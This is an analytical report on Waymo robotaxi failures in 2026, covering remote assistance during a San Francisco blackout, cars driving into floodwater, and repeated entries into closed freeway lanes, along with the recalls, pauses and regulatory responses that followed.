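Remote agents respond to individual requests rather than watching a particular car or group of cars. When the software has low confidence about a situation, it sends a request, which Waymo's system passes to an available agent with the right certification. The agent can view live video from the car's cameras and answer a question or suggest a path, then returns to a pool for the next request. Tasks range from simple checks, such as whether the car is clean, to finding a way around an obstacle.

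The agents cannot steer, brake or accelerate. The software decides whether to follow their advice, and McNamara cites a video in which a car held off on a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into it. The one partial exception is for a car stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, which a specially trained agent can prompt to creep forward at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. By contrast, Tesla wrote in its own reply to Markey that its remote staff can take direct control of a car as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

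Waymo's most experienced agents belong to its Event Response Team, which works entirely in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to police and riders, and arrange towing. At the March hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its responses to emergency hotline calls. The backlog of requests from cars at intersections therefore made it harder for the city to get those cars moved.

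Waymo's main safeguard against human error is that its software can reject advice, but this did not prevent the violation on East Oltorf Street. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, also told the supervisors that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car even when firefighters reach them.

In the Times article, Koopman raised the broader objection that the cars often fail to detect that they are in trouble and so never request help. In December they had the opposite problem and requested help too often. But undetected trouble limits what Waymo can achieve by hiring more remote staff, who can help only with the problems that the software detects.

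### How many there are and how fast they answer

In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They worked at two sites in the United States (Arizona and Michigan) and two in the Philippines, with about half of the staff in each country. McNamara's letter lists the ratio of staff to cars as too sensitive to share, but includes both numbers needed to calculate it.

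If Waymo had the same number of agents in December, assigning all of them to San Francisco would still have left one for every 12 of the 829 cars in the affected area. If Waymo has not added staff, each agent covered about 64 cars by November 2026 because the fleet has grown since then.

Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help. McNamara wrote that software improvements had cut the number of requests per mile, but withheld the figure as a trade secret. The California rate that Hubbard reported, about four uses per 100 rides, is a partial substitute. An average like that is useful for planning an ordinary shift but of little use for planning for a blackout, when the need for help rises across a city at once.

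Waymo says that its average response time, from request to answer, is "a matter of seconds". This includes the agent's own work and the network delay, which has a one-way median of about 150 milliseconds for the American sites and 250 for those abroad. Markey had also asked for the worst case, but Waymo did not provide it. The 1,593 stops suggest that on December 20 the worst case was at least several minutes.

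### The argument over staff in the Philippines

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on February 4, 2026, Peña acknowledged under questioning that Waymo used staff in the Philippines, but could not say how many of the staff worked abroad (Tangermann, 2026, *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*). Peña stressed that they "provide guidance" and "do not remotely drive the vehicles". Markey, a Democrat, replied that using overseas staff was itself a safety issue. He said they might be working from outdated information and might be easier targets for hackers, and that nobody knew whether they had American driver's licenses. He also objected to sending the jobs abroad. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that Buddy Carter, a Republican member of the House, raised concerns as well.

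McNamara answered some of these points in a letter of February 17. The agents in the Philippines need a local driver's license, a clean driving record and good English, and Waymo trains them in the road rules where its cars drive. They do not handle the most complex cases. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, reviewed the remote assistance program in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's own guidelines.

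Markey had sent similar questions to six other companies. His office concluded in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published at the end of March, that Waymo was the only one of the seven with remote staff overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of those workers had no American license. All seven had refused to disclose how often their cars needed help. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said his office was working on a bill to restrict the use of remote staff.

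The evidence that the agents' location matters is weak. The report cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds made remote driving dangerous, but Waymo's agents do not drive the cars. Its example of harmful advice is the East Oltorf Street case, in which the agent who gave the wrong answer was in Michigan. In the power cut, the extra tenth of a second it took to reach the Philippines was trivial next to a wait of two minutes or more. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told San Francisco's supervisors that the staff's location "had no implications" for what happened, and nothing that has come out since contradicts this. Overseas staff may still pose a separate security risk.

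Supervisor Bilal Mahmood also asked about the number of staff, and Jain answered that Waymo analyzes demand closely and can increase the supply of agents to match. On December 20 it did not do so fast enough. Markey's complaint about secrecy is stronger than the one about geography, because outsiders cannot judge whether 70 people are enough without knowing how often the cars need help and how quickly they get it at the busiest times.

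### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote assistance. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, and the cars there take this into account when they reach a dark traffic light. At the March hearing, Jain said that in such cases "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Both measures were in place by the end of January. In the example above, marking the blackout keeps the queue from forming, and the alert gives Waymo a chance to act while the queue is still short.

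The drawback of the change is that the cars now cross some intersections without the human check that Waymo once considered prudent. Their record of 7,000 crossings is reassuring, although Waymo has not disclosed how many involved a remote worker. Information about an outage also does not help a car respond to police officers directing traffic, as they were that evening, and manual traffic control led to one of the November 2026 recalls.

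Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response program, told the supervisors that the company took "full responsibility for the communication gaps" and had improved its staffing for major incidents. But Cooper had no figure for how many people it had added. Waymo also said that it had given its hotline dispatchers more training and introduced a way to rank problems by urgency. The city had asked that Waymo's software automatically take in the city's "avoid the area" notices, which tell companies to keep their cars away from an emergency, but Cooper would not commit to this. Supervisor Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED the next day that Waymo's support system was adequate for "the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

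In its January filing, Waymo argued that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issues that the CPUC needed to address in its new rules, partly because the company had already identified improvements itself.

### Whether the changes have been tested

No blackout on a similar scale appears to have hit Waymo's service since. On December 25, the company paused rides in San Francisco after forecasters warned of flash floods and power cuts, according to a CNBC report summarized in *Waymo Updates Vehicles to Better Handle Power Outages*. The pause kept its cars from facing a possible second outage within days of the first.

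A storm on November 18, 2026 tested Waymo's emergency planning with flooded streets instead of dark traffic lights. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused Bay Area service around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Even so, one car blocked a flooded intersection at Oak and Cole Streets and another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several robotaxis had caused traffic jams by then. Waymo prepared earlier than it had in December 2025 but still did not get every car off the road in time. Its cars had also stalled in the crowds at the Fourth of July fireworks, even though Waymo had planned with the city.

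An earthquake would be a harder test than either, because it could cut power, block roads and bring down cellular networks at the same time. Cars without a connection could not receive Waymo's blackout warning. Waymo says that a car that loses contact with remote staff can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. After an earthquake, hundreds of cars might have to do that at once, on streets that emergency vehicles need. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require companies to prove that they could handle an earthquake.

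## Driving into floodwater in Texas

Waymo's cars had been getting stuck in floodwater for more than a year before the November 2026 storm in San Francisco. In the most serious case, on April 20, 2026, a flood in San Antonio carried an empty car into a creek. Waymo responded by restricting where and when its cars drive in heavy rain and said a permanent remedy would follow. A month later, more of its cars got stuck in Atlanta, and Waymo stopped carrying passengers there and in much of Texas.

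### The car in Salado Creek

Waymo opened a limited service in San Antonio in February, with dozens of cars covering about 60 square miles. On April 20 the city's airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain, according to WMMO (2026), a radio station. That night an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The system detected water that the car might not be able to cross. The car slowed but drove on, and the flood swept it into Salado Creek.

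Nobody was hurt. Recovering the car took most of Friday, April 24, according to *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*, a San Antonio Express-News report carried by Government Technology. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall the same day.

Waymo's cars had been caught in floodwater before. About two weeks earlier, another car was caught in high water at McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive in San Antonio. In September 2025, a storm in Phoenix trapped cars with passengers inside, and Waymo paused service there for three days. People in Austin had also filmed Waymo cars stalling on flooded streets, according to SFist's *Glitch allows Waymos to enter flooded roads prompts probe voluntary recall* (2026).

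Waymo's chronology for NHTSA starts on April 20 and includes none of these events. Some of them may have had other causes, or happened on slower roads that the recall does not cover. But the McCullough Avenue case was a warning to Waymo in the same city two weeks before the company lost a car, and neither Waymo nor the press has described any new restriction that followed.

### Why slowing down was the wrong response

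In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that on higher-speed roads, a car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane." The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with systems produced since March 2022, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. This defect seems to have been in the cars much longer than the school bus defect, which appeared with a single software release. That suggests Waymo had never fully prepared the software for deep water on fast roads.

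Waymo left the field for the cause blank, so the public record does not explain why the car kept going. What follows is inference.

Slowing down is a sensible response to most uncertain hazards. If a camera picks up something that could be a plastic bag or a piece of metal, a slower car has more time to identify it and needs less distance to stop. A collision would also be less severe, because a car at 20 mph has a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 40 mph. Software that brakes gently for a possible hazard and hard for a certain one will do well most of the time, including on most wet roads, where the water is shallow.

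The main danger in a flood comes from the water's depth and current. Once the water lifts the tires off the road, the brakes and steering no longer work, even if the car entered slowly. Slowing down helps only if the car uses the extra time to reassess the water and can still stop before it gets too deep.

Losing a car is also far worse than stopping for a puddle the car could have crossed. If it is 1,000 times as bad, stopping is the better choice whenever the chance that the water is impassable exceeds 1 in 1,000. The car should therefore stop even if it has a 99 percent chance of getting through. The acceptable risk would be even lower with a passenger on board.

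Stopping also has risks. On a 40 mph road in heavy rain, another driver may hit a stationary car from behind, and a fleet that stopped for every large puddle would block streets much as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut. This may be why the defect affected only faster roads. The software may have slowed the car as a compromise between the risk of stopping in traffic and the risk of entering the water. If so, it was a poor compromise, because a slow car on a fast road can still be hit from behind, and this one also drove into the flood.

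The car also has to judge how deep the water is, which is hard because cameras, lidar and radar mostly detect its surface. Human drivers have trouble judging depth too, but they can watch what happens to other cars or turn back if they are unsure. Waymo has not explained how its software estimates depth, or how confident it must be before it treats a lane as impassable.

### Narrower operating limits as a remedy

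Waymo applied an interim remedy to all 3,791 vehicles on April 20, within hours of losing the car. To make the cars less likely to meet a flood on a faster road, it used weather controls to restrict when they may drive and map changes to restrict where. Waymo told TTNews, a transport news site, in a statement that it was limiting access to higher-speed roads where flash floods might occur.

Avoiding bad weather is an old idea at Waymo. A company post (Waymo, 2019) opens with a family joke that the way to learn to drive on ice is not to. Avoidance is useful in an emergency because Waymo can restrict the whole fleet much faster than it can write and test new driving software, and keeping cars away from flooded roads prevents them from driving into the water.

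But the interim restrictions do not change how a car responds if it still meets deep water on a fast road. They depend on Waymo knowing where the water is or soon will be.

Information about local weather is often poor because weather stations are typically at airports. Waymo (2022) wrote that conditions can differ even between San Francisco's airport and the city's Sunset district, and the company introduced its own weather map to fill such gaps. Flooding is even harder to predict, because it depends on the slope of the street and the state of the drains as well as on rainfall. Burst water mains can also cause floods, and Waymo did not answer when a reporter asked how a car would respond to one.

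### Atlanta, one month later

On May 20, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). An unoccupied Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of a Waymo in the city standing in water almost up to its headlights.

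Waymo said the storm had developed too quickly for its safeguards. The car was already stuck when the National Weather Service issued its first flood alert, and Waymo's own triggers had not yet taken effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. The flood also submerged several human-driven cars, and the authorities closed the northbound lanes of a downtown highway.

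The company said that it had to recover only one vehicle and that "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid". One passenger's account gives an idea of what that phrase covers. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, got stuck three times in one Waymo, and a 20-minute trip took two and a half hours. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes the three stops:

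1. The car tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church parking lot.
2. About 15 minutes later, it entered a flooded road near Morehouse College at normal speed. It jerked and stopped for 5 to 10 minutes before getting out by itself.
3. Near Mechanicsville, it got stuck under a bridge. Other cars were passing more easily in the left lane, but the Waymo chose the right lane, where the water was deeper.

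Knudsen said an agent had to reverse the car manually after the first and third stops. Waymo maintains that its remote staff cannot drive the cars, so the agent may instead have suggested a path that the software followed. Waymo's app estimated that roadside help would take 54 minutes. After Knudsen spoke to an agent, an Uber with a human driver came in about 20 minutes. Waymo later said the robotaxi had left without a tow.

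The second stop matters most for the recall. In the defect Waymo reported, the car first detects the water and slows down. According to Knudsen, this car did not slow down, so it may have missed the water or judged it harmless. Software that makes a car stop when it recognizes a flood would not help if the car failed to recognize one. The first stop shows another weakness, because a Waymo normally pulls over to make itself safe, and in a flood the place it chooses may be under water.

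Waymo seems to have recognized that the problem was broader than the recall's wording suggested. After the storm, it said it would refine its operations in extreme weather and improve the cars' ability "to detect and avoid flash flood conditions".

### The pauses in May

By May 21, Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and in San Antonio, where it had not carried riders since April, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* adds Nashville. In the same week, Waymo took its cars off freeways because of trouble in construction zones (SFist, 2026).

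Waymo paused service in Atlanta after cars got stuck in a flood, but said it had paused Dallas and Houston "out of an abundance of caution for the forecasted severe weather" (Click2Houston, *Waymo temporarily pauses driverless ride service in Houston*, 2026). Forecasters expected several rounds of storms around Houston over the Memorial Day weekend.

Waymo resumed service in Atlanta on Wednesday, May 27. At about the same time, it said rides had resumed in every city where it had paused them, but the Atlanta Journal-Constitution article that reported this statement still described San Antonio as paused. The San Antonio pause lasted at least a month and was already Waymo's longest known stoppage by April 28. During the pause, Waymo's cars kept driving around the city with specialists on board to test the system.

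| Pause began (2026) | Where | Reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | San Antonio | Flood swept away a car | At least a month |
| May 20 or 21 | Atlanta | Cars stuck in flooded streets | About a week |
| Late May | Austin, Dallas, Houston, Nashville | Severe weather, mostly forecast | About a week at most |
| November 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | Cars stuck in flooded streets | From about 11 a.m. until after 3 p.m. |
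| November 23 | San Francisco Bay Area | Forecast storms and very high tides | From 4 a.m. |

### No sign of a final remedy

In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required an amended report describing a final remedy. Almost seven months later, as of early December, none appears to be public. NHTSA did publish Waymo's amended report for the freeway recall, dated July 2.

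The software may nonetheless have changed. In May, Waymo said its engineers were continuing to develop and introduce updates for flooded roads. But without an amended report, outsiders cannot tell whether a car that detects deep water on a fast road will now stop.

Several Waymo cars got stuck in floodwater during the November 18 storm in San Francisco, despite the company's preparations and seven months of tighter weather precautions. This is some evidence that the wider problem remains, but it is unclear from the reports whether the cars detected the water or whether the streets were fast enough for the recall to apply.

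### The cost of staying off the road

Five days after that storm, Waymo acted earlier, pausing its whole Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on the Monday of Thanksgiving week, November 23, because severe storms and the highest tides of the year were forecast. City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, and Mayor Lurie said "we appreciate their decision", according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). But Lurie also advised people with holiday plans to run errands and travel that Monday, when Waymo was already closed.

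A pause like this loses more rides in a large market. If Waymo's California rides in September were split between San Francisco and Los Angeles in proportion to its cars there, each day without service in the Bay Area would mean almost 30,000 fewer rides. San Antonio had only dozens of cars. At the same rate per car, 40 cars would take about a month to provide that many rides, so the long pause there may have lost about as many rides as a single day without service in the Bay Area.

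Waymo's closures are harder on riders because they are most likely in heavy rain, when people who would walk, cycle or wait for a bus on a dry day may particularly want a car. Waymo acknowledged in May that "riders count on us to get around". Those riders need another way to travel in a storm, such as the human-driven car Knudsen used.

If Waymo waits for clear signs of a flood before suspending service, a fast storm can trap its cars, as in Atlanta. If it suspends service whenever a flood is possible, it will also cancel rides on days when the streets stay passable. Waymo could operate in more bad weather if its cars could reliably recognize deep water and turn back. Until they can, both problems will grow as the company adds cars in places with frequent heavy rain, such as Houston and Tampa.

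## Entering closed freeway lanes

On April 20, 2026, the day a flood carried off the car in San Antonio, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting about cars that had driven into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. By late November, the problem had led to two recalls, two nationwide pauses in freeway service and a ban in California.

### Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo described one event from April 11 and five from April 19 in the report that NHTSA published as recall 26E035. In each, a car failed to recognize ramp-closure signs, drove past them and entered a construction zone.

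These closures were planned in advance, so Waymo could in principle have known about them and routed its cars around them. As Waymo's first response, the committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its awareness of freeway closures and how it handled them. Waymo did not specify where the restrictions applied or when they ended.

On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes closed for construction. This time the freeway itself was open, and the cars drove between the cones separating the closed lane from the one next to it. A list of closed ramps would not necessarily have prevented this, because the cars were allowed on the freeway and had to detect which lanes they could use.

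The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again until Waymo could identify and address the root causes. Waymo publicly confirmed the pause on May 21, saying it needed to "integrate recent technical learnings into our software". SFist (2026) noted that the company cited no specific incident. The public did not learn that seven cars had been involved until the recall report appeared in June.

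In May, Waymo also said that its cars navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, the 13 entries between April 11 and May 18 amount to about one in every 29,000 encounters. But the daily count seems to include ordinary streets, where construction is common and traffic is slower, so this rate is a poor measure of how the cars perform on freeways.

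The average also doesn't show that 12 of the 13 entries happened on just two days. Because the cars run the same software, if one mistakenly enters a closure, the next is likely to do the same. Waymo has not disclosed whether the seven Bay Area cars entered the same closure. If they did, the first car's mistake should have alerted Waymo to the problem, but the company did not keep the other six out.

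### Elliot Slade's ride

Elliot Slade and a partner were passengers in one of the Bay Area cars. Slade said the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", where several lanes came together (The Washington Times, 2026).

*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a May 19 post in which Slade described the rest of the ride. Slade wrote that the car "blasted through cones", swerved near huge trucks and "sped away from the cops". Slade felt "utterly helpless" and concluded that the cars were not ready for highways. According to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, Waymo offered three free rides to a passenger who had feared dying, apparently Slade.

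The video in the post is mostly audio, so it does not establish what the car did at each moment. But the account fits Waymo's explanation well, since a car might cross a line of cones to avoid hazards such as merging lanes and large trucks. Slade's claim about the police is harder to assess. The car may not have been reacting to them at all, because software that had not recognized the construction zone had no obvious basis for treating the sirens as directed at the car.

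### The two causes

Waymo said a car might enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed because it failed to recognize the zone, wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It did not say how many cars each cause had affected. The Phoenix entries appear to be recognition failures, since Waymo wrote that the cars did not recognize the signs. For the Bay Area, it named both causes.

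Recognizing a closed lane is difficult because the car's map may still show it as open. Crews mark the closure with temporary objects, such as signs, cones, flashing arrows and parked trucks, which they may arrange differently each night. The software has to combine these clues and conclude that the map is wrong. At 65 mph the car covers about 95 feet every second, so the software has little time. The gaps between the cones are also wide enough for a car to drive through.

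Even a car that recognizes the zone can enter it if its software ranks the dangers badly. The software may rate an empty lane behind cones as the safest place on a crowded freeway because it has no traffic. The dangers there are people on foot, parked machinery and missing pavement, which the car may not detect until it has crossed the cones.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two causes can combine, though Waymo's software is far more complex. Suppose the software assigns a penalty of 50 to staying next to a merging truck and a penalty of 100 to entering a construction zone. If it estimates a 40 percent chance that the next lane is a construction zone, the expected penalty for moving into that lane is 40. That is less than 50, so the car crosses the cones.

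Waymo could correct this in two ways. If better recognition makes the car 70 percent sure, the expected cost of crossing rises to 70. If the car remains 40 percent sure but the software doubles the cost of entering a construction zone, the expected cost rises to 80. In both cases, the car stays where it is.

Neither change is enough in every case, which is a good reason to make both, as Waymo did in June. A car that estimates only a 10 percent chance that the lane is closed will still cross after the cost doubles from 100 to 200, because the expected cost of crossing is just 20. If the truck comes so close that staying has a cost of 110, a car using the original cost of 100 will cross even when it estimates a 100 percent chance that the lane is closed.

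### What the June remedy changed

The Safety Board reviewed the problem on June 1, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on June 8. Waymo reported it to the regulator on June 12, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all with the fifth-generation driving system and capable of driverless freeway trips. This excluded the new Ojai vans, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*.

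In the first version of the recall report, which NHTSA published on June 17, Waymo promised only "software improvements" and "additional operational protocols". The amended version of July 2 is more specific. The remedy had six parts:

- The software became better at recognizing freeway construction zones. This addresses the first cause directly.
- It now ranked construction zones more appropriately against other freeway hazards. This addresses the second cause.
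- A car that detected it might be in a construction zone would slow down. This does not keep the car out, but it gives the car more time to react to a worker.
- A car that detected it might be in a construction zone would respond better to emergency vehicles. This part seems to answer Slade's complaint about the police.
- Waymo changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and reduce the chance of a car entering one. This is most relevant to Phoenix, where the April measures had a similar purpose.
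- Remote assistance gained more ability to help a car that had entered a freeway construction zone. Waymo did not explain what the agents could now do.

Three of these six changes take effect only once a car is, or may be, inside a construction zone, so Waymo evidently did not expect the other three to keep every car out. This was prudent, because a car that enters a closed lane and slows down is much less dangerous than one that continues at freeway speed.

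However, two of the three, the lower speed and the response to emergency vehicles, depend on the car detecting that it may be in a closed lane, so a car that misses the cones altogether will not slow down for them. The amended report also does not describe how Waymo tested the remedy, or how reliably a car had to stay out of a closed lane before the company would let the fleet back on freeways.

### When the cars returned

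Waymo began installing the new software on June 16, and every car had it by June 29. Waymo wrote in the amended report that it had begun resuming freeway operations on June 25, but the Times dated the return to late July, as did Hubbard in the analysis of California's trip data.

Reports from the time support the later date for passengers. On July 29, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported that freeway rides were returning, starting in Phoenix. Gizmodo reported that San Francisco and Los Angeles would follow within days. Barmann wrote on July 30 that the cars would return to Bay Area freeways "in the coming days".

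The two dates are compatible if they refer to different things. Waymo wrote of "freeway operations" in June, which could mean cars that were empty or carried only employees, as in the early stages of service in a new city. It could also mean a few public rides before the wider return. Waymo has not said which, but most riders had no freeway trips for about ten weeks, from the committee's decision on May 19 to the announcement on July 29.

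If the cars did drive on freeways without public riders between those dates, Waymo had about five weeks to observe the new software in use. Its findings are not public. At the end of July, it was confident enough to announce a return to freeways across its whole service area, "including areas with construction".

### Burlingame and Interstate 280

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

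The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were carrying out a traffic break, a way to hold cars back without a barrier. In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on moves to the front of the traffic, weaves across the lanes and gradually slows down. The other drivers stay behind it, leaving an empty stretch of road ahead where a crew can clear debris or set out cones.

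The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past before the police blocked its way, according to Rivers. Potter describes a video, widely shared online, in which an officer swerved in front of the car to force it to slow down.

A traffic break differs from a row of cones because no sign or barrier marks the road ahead as closed, and the lane next to the patrol car may be empty. On an ordinary freeway, a car can change lanes to overtake a slow vehicle. During a traffic break, the software has to treat the patrol car's lights and weaving as an order to every vehicle behind it.

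The June remedy probably did not cover the Interstate 280 incident. It improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. No account of the incident mentions a construction zone, and a crew may need a traffic break because it has not yet set up a zone. Waymo has not publicly explained why the car tried to pass.

### California's freeway ban

On November 11, the California DMV modified Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman attributed the decision to "recurring incursions" into construction zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present. The DMV had concluded that this was an "imminent hazard to public safety". Groveman said the attempt to pass the traffic break had also contributed.

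The repetition seems to have mattered most to the DMV. Groveman pointed out that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed May 18. By then, the department had already seen Waymo withdraw from freeways, update its software and return.

To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. According to Potter, the department wants proof that the driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards. The department will review what Waymo submits but has set no timetable. Neither KQED nor Potter mentions a numerical standard, so it is unclear how much evidence Waymo needs.

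KQED wrote that the order bars both operating and testing on freeways. But Waymo told reporters it was still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. The most likely explanation is that the order covers only driverless testing, though Waymo may have been referring to other states.

The order became public on November 17, six days after it took effect. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that by then Waymo had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets to "evaluate our performance". It is not clear when the cars outside California left the freeways, so some may have kept driving on them for several days after the DMV called the practice an imminent hazard.

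Before the pause, Waymo offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). These are only five of Waymo's markets, but they include the three largest, so the pause affected most of its cars. The cars continued to carry passengers on other roads.

### The second recall

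Waymo filed a second freeway recall, 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles, on November 19, along with the one on manual traffic control at intersections. Claims Journal reported that a car might enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, in what the company called unusual circumstances. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways until it has a final remedy.

Unlike the June recall, this one includes the sixth generation of the driving system, which is used in the Ojai vans Waymo is using to expand. The newer sensors evidently do not remove the defect. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, writes that the incidents involved both generations but does not give a number for each.

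The recall report lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6, according to Rivers and Wilkins, and three more on November 9, according to Rivers. Wilkins quotes the report as saying that the cars in the later three "entered freeway lanes that were marked with cones as being closed for construction". These incidents happened three days after Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes".

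The dates do not quite match the DMV's account. Potter places the three cars near Burlingame on November 5, while the recall report lists three cars entering closed lanes on November 9. These could be two separate events. If so, the Burlingame cars belong to the first group of incidents, and the department's public explanation omits the November 9 event, which happened two days before its order.

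They could also be the same event, misdated in one of the accounts. KQED wrote on Tuesday, November 17, that both the Burlingame entry and the traffic break had happened "last week", which fits November 9 better than November 5. But Potter's dates are specific, and the recall report's wording allows for an earlier event, so two events seem somewhat more likely.

The total is 11 incidents whichever date is correct, but the date affects how the ban looks. If the Burlingame cars entered the closure on November 9, the DMV was responding to a failure that came after Waymo's latest update. If they entered it on November 5, the main incident behind the order came before that update, although the update still failed within days.

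It is also unclear whether the recall covers the traffic break. Rivers presents it as part of the background, and the first group of incidents ends on November 6, the date Potter gives for the traffic break. But Waymo described the defect as driving in closed lanes, and a traffic break does not close a lane in the usual sense. Since the other recall concerns intersections, Waymo could fix both defects as described and still have a car that tries to overtake a rolling police roadblock. The DMV's broader terms should cover this because they require a reliable response to emergency vehicles.

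### Whether the fixes held

Waymo tried three times to keep its cars out of closed lanes while still letting them drive on freeways. More entries followed each time.

| Measure | Date | Next known entries |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary freeway restrictions and better awareness of closures | From April 20 | Seven cars on May 18 |
| Software and operating changes under the first recall | On every car by June 29 | Eight incidents from October 1 to November 6 |
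| Update to reduce exposure to closed lanes | November 6 | Three cars on November 9 |
| No driverless freeway service | November 11 in California, by November 17 elsewhere | None reported |

The June remedy may still have helped. Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, or about 2.4 a week. It reported 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, or about 1.9 a week. The fleet was larger in the fall, so the rate per car fell more than the weekly rate. But Waymo hasn't published the freeway miles driven or the closures encountered in each period, and a proper comparison would need one or the other. The spring count is also incomplete, because the committee considered "other events" that the company did not list.

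The accounts of the recall mention no entries in the two months between passengers' return to freeways and October 1. The reason is unclear. If there were none, the remedy worked for a while and then something changed, such as the software, the amount of freeway driving or the kinds of closures the cars encountered. Alternatively, there may have been earlier entries that Waymo did not include in the count.

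The public record does not show which part of the remedy fell short. Wilkins quotes the DMV as describing the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, but links to the recall report. If the wording is Waymo's own, it suggests that recognition was still a problem after the June update. It does not mention the other cause, the ranking of hazards, though "failing to avoid" could cover that.

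Waymo's wording for the November 6 update suggests a different kind of measure, one that reduces a car's exposure to closed lanes, for example by sending it on another route. Like the April measures and the flood restrictions, this works only where Waymo knows about the hazard in advance.

Waymo also responded more slowly in the fall. In the spring, its committee restricted freeway driving the day after the five Phoenix events and again the day after the seven in the Bay Area. In the fall, eight incidents occurred over five weeks, and no public account mentions a comparable restriction before the DMV acted. The spacing of the incidents may explain the delay, since a single car in a closed lane is easier to mistake for an exception than seven in a day. But by October Waymo already knew of the defect and had told NHTSA that it had a remedy, so even one new case was a reason to doubt that remedy.

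### Waymo's reply

In June, Waymo described the defect as "an area of improvement" and stressed that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily (Quartz, 2026). In November, it called the new episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said it was working with California officials to return to freeways. A spokesperson later described the two recalls as "standard steps" in refining the technology as it reaches "more complex driving environments".

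Waymo has reported 24 entries into closed freeway lanes to NHTSA since April. They are rare compared with the number of trips, but it is hard to defend calling them "isolated". They occurred in at least two metropolitan areas, in both spring and fall, and they share a defect for which Waymo has issued two recalls.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the fall incidents, and InsideEVs found no reports of injuries or deaths linked to the spring ones. But 24 entries into closed lanes are too few to show that the risk is low. Even if one entry in 20 injured somebody, 24 entries would pass without an injury about 29 percent of the time. Road workers are the most exposed, since they may be on foot and rely on drivers to stay on the other side of the cones.

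### Still off the freeways

The cars were still off freeways when Rivers reported on the recalls on November 30, and Waymo does not appear to have announced a return by early December. If this pause lasts as long as the first, it will end in late January 2027.

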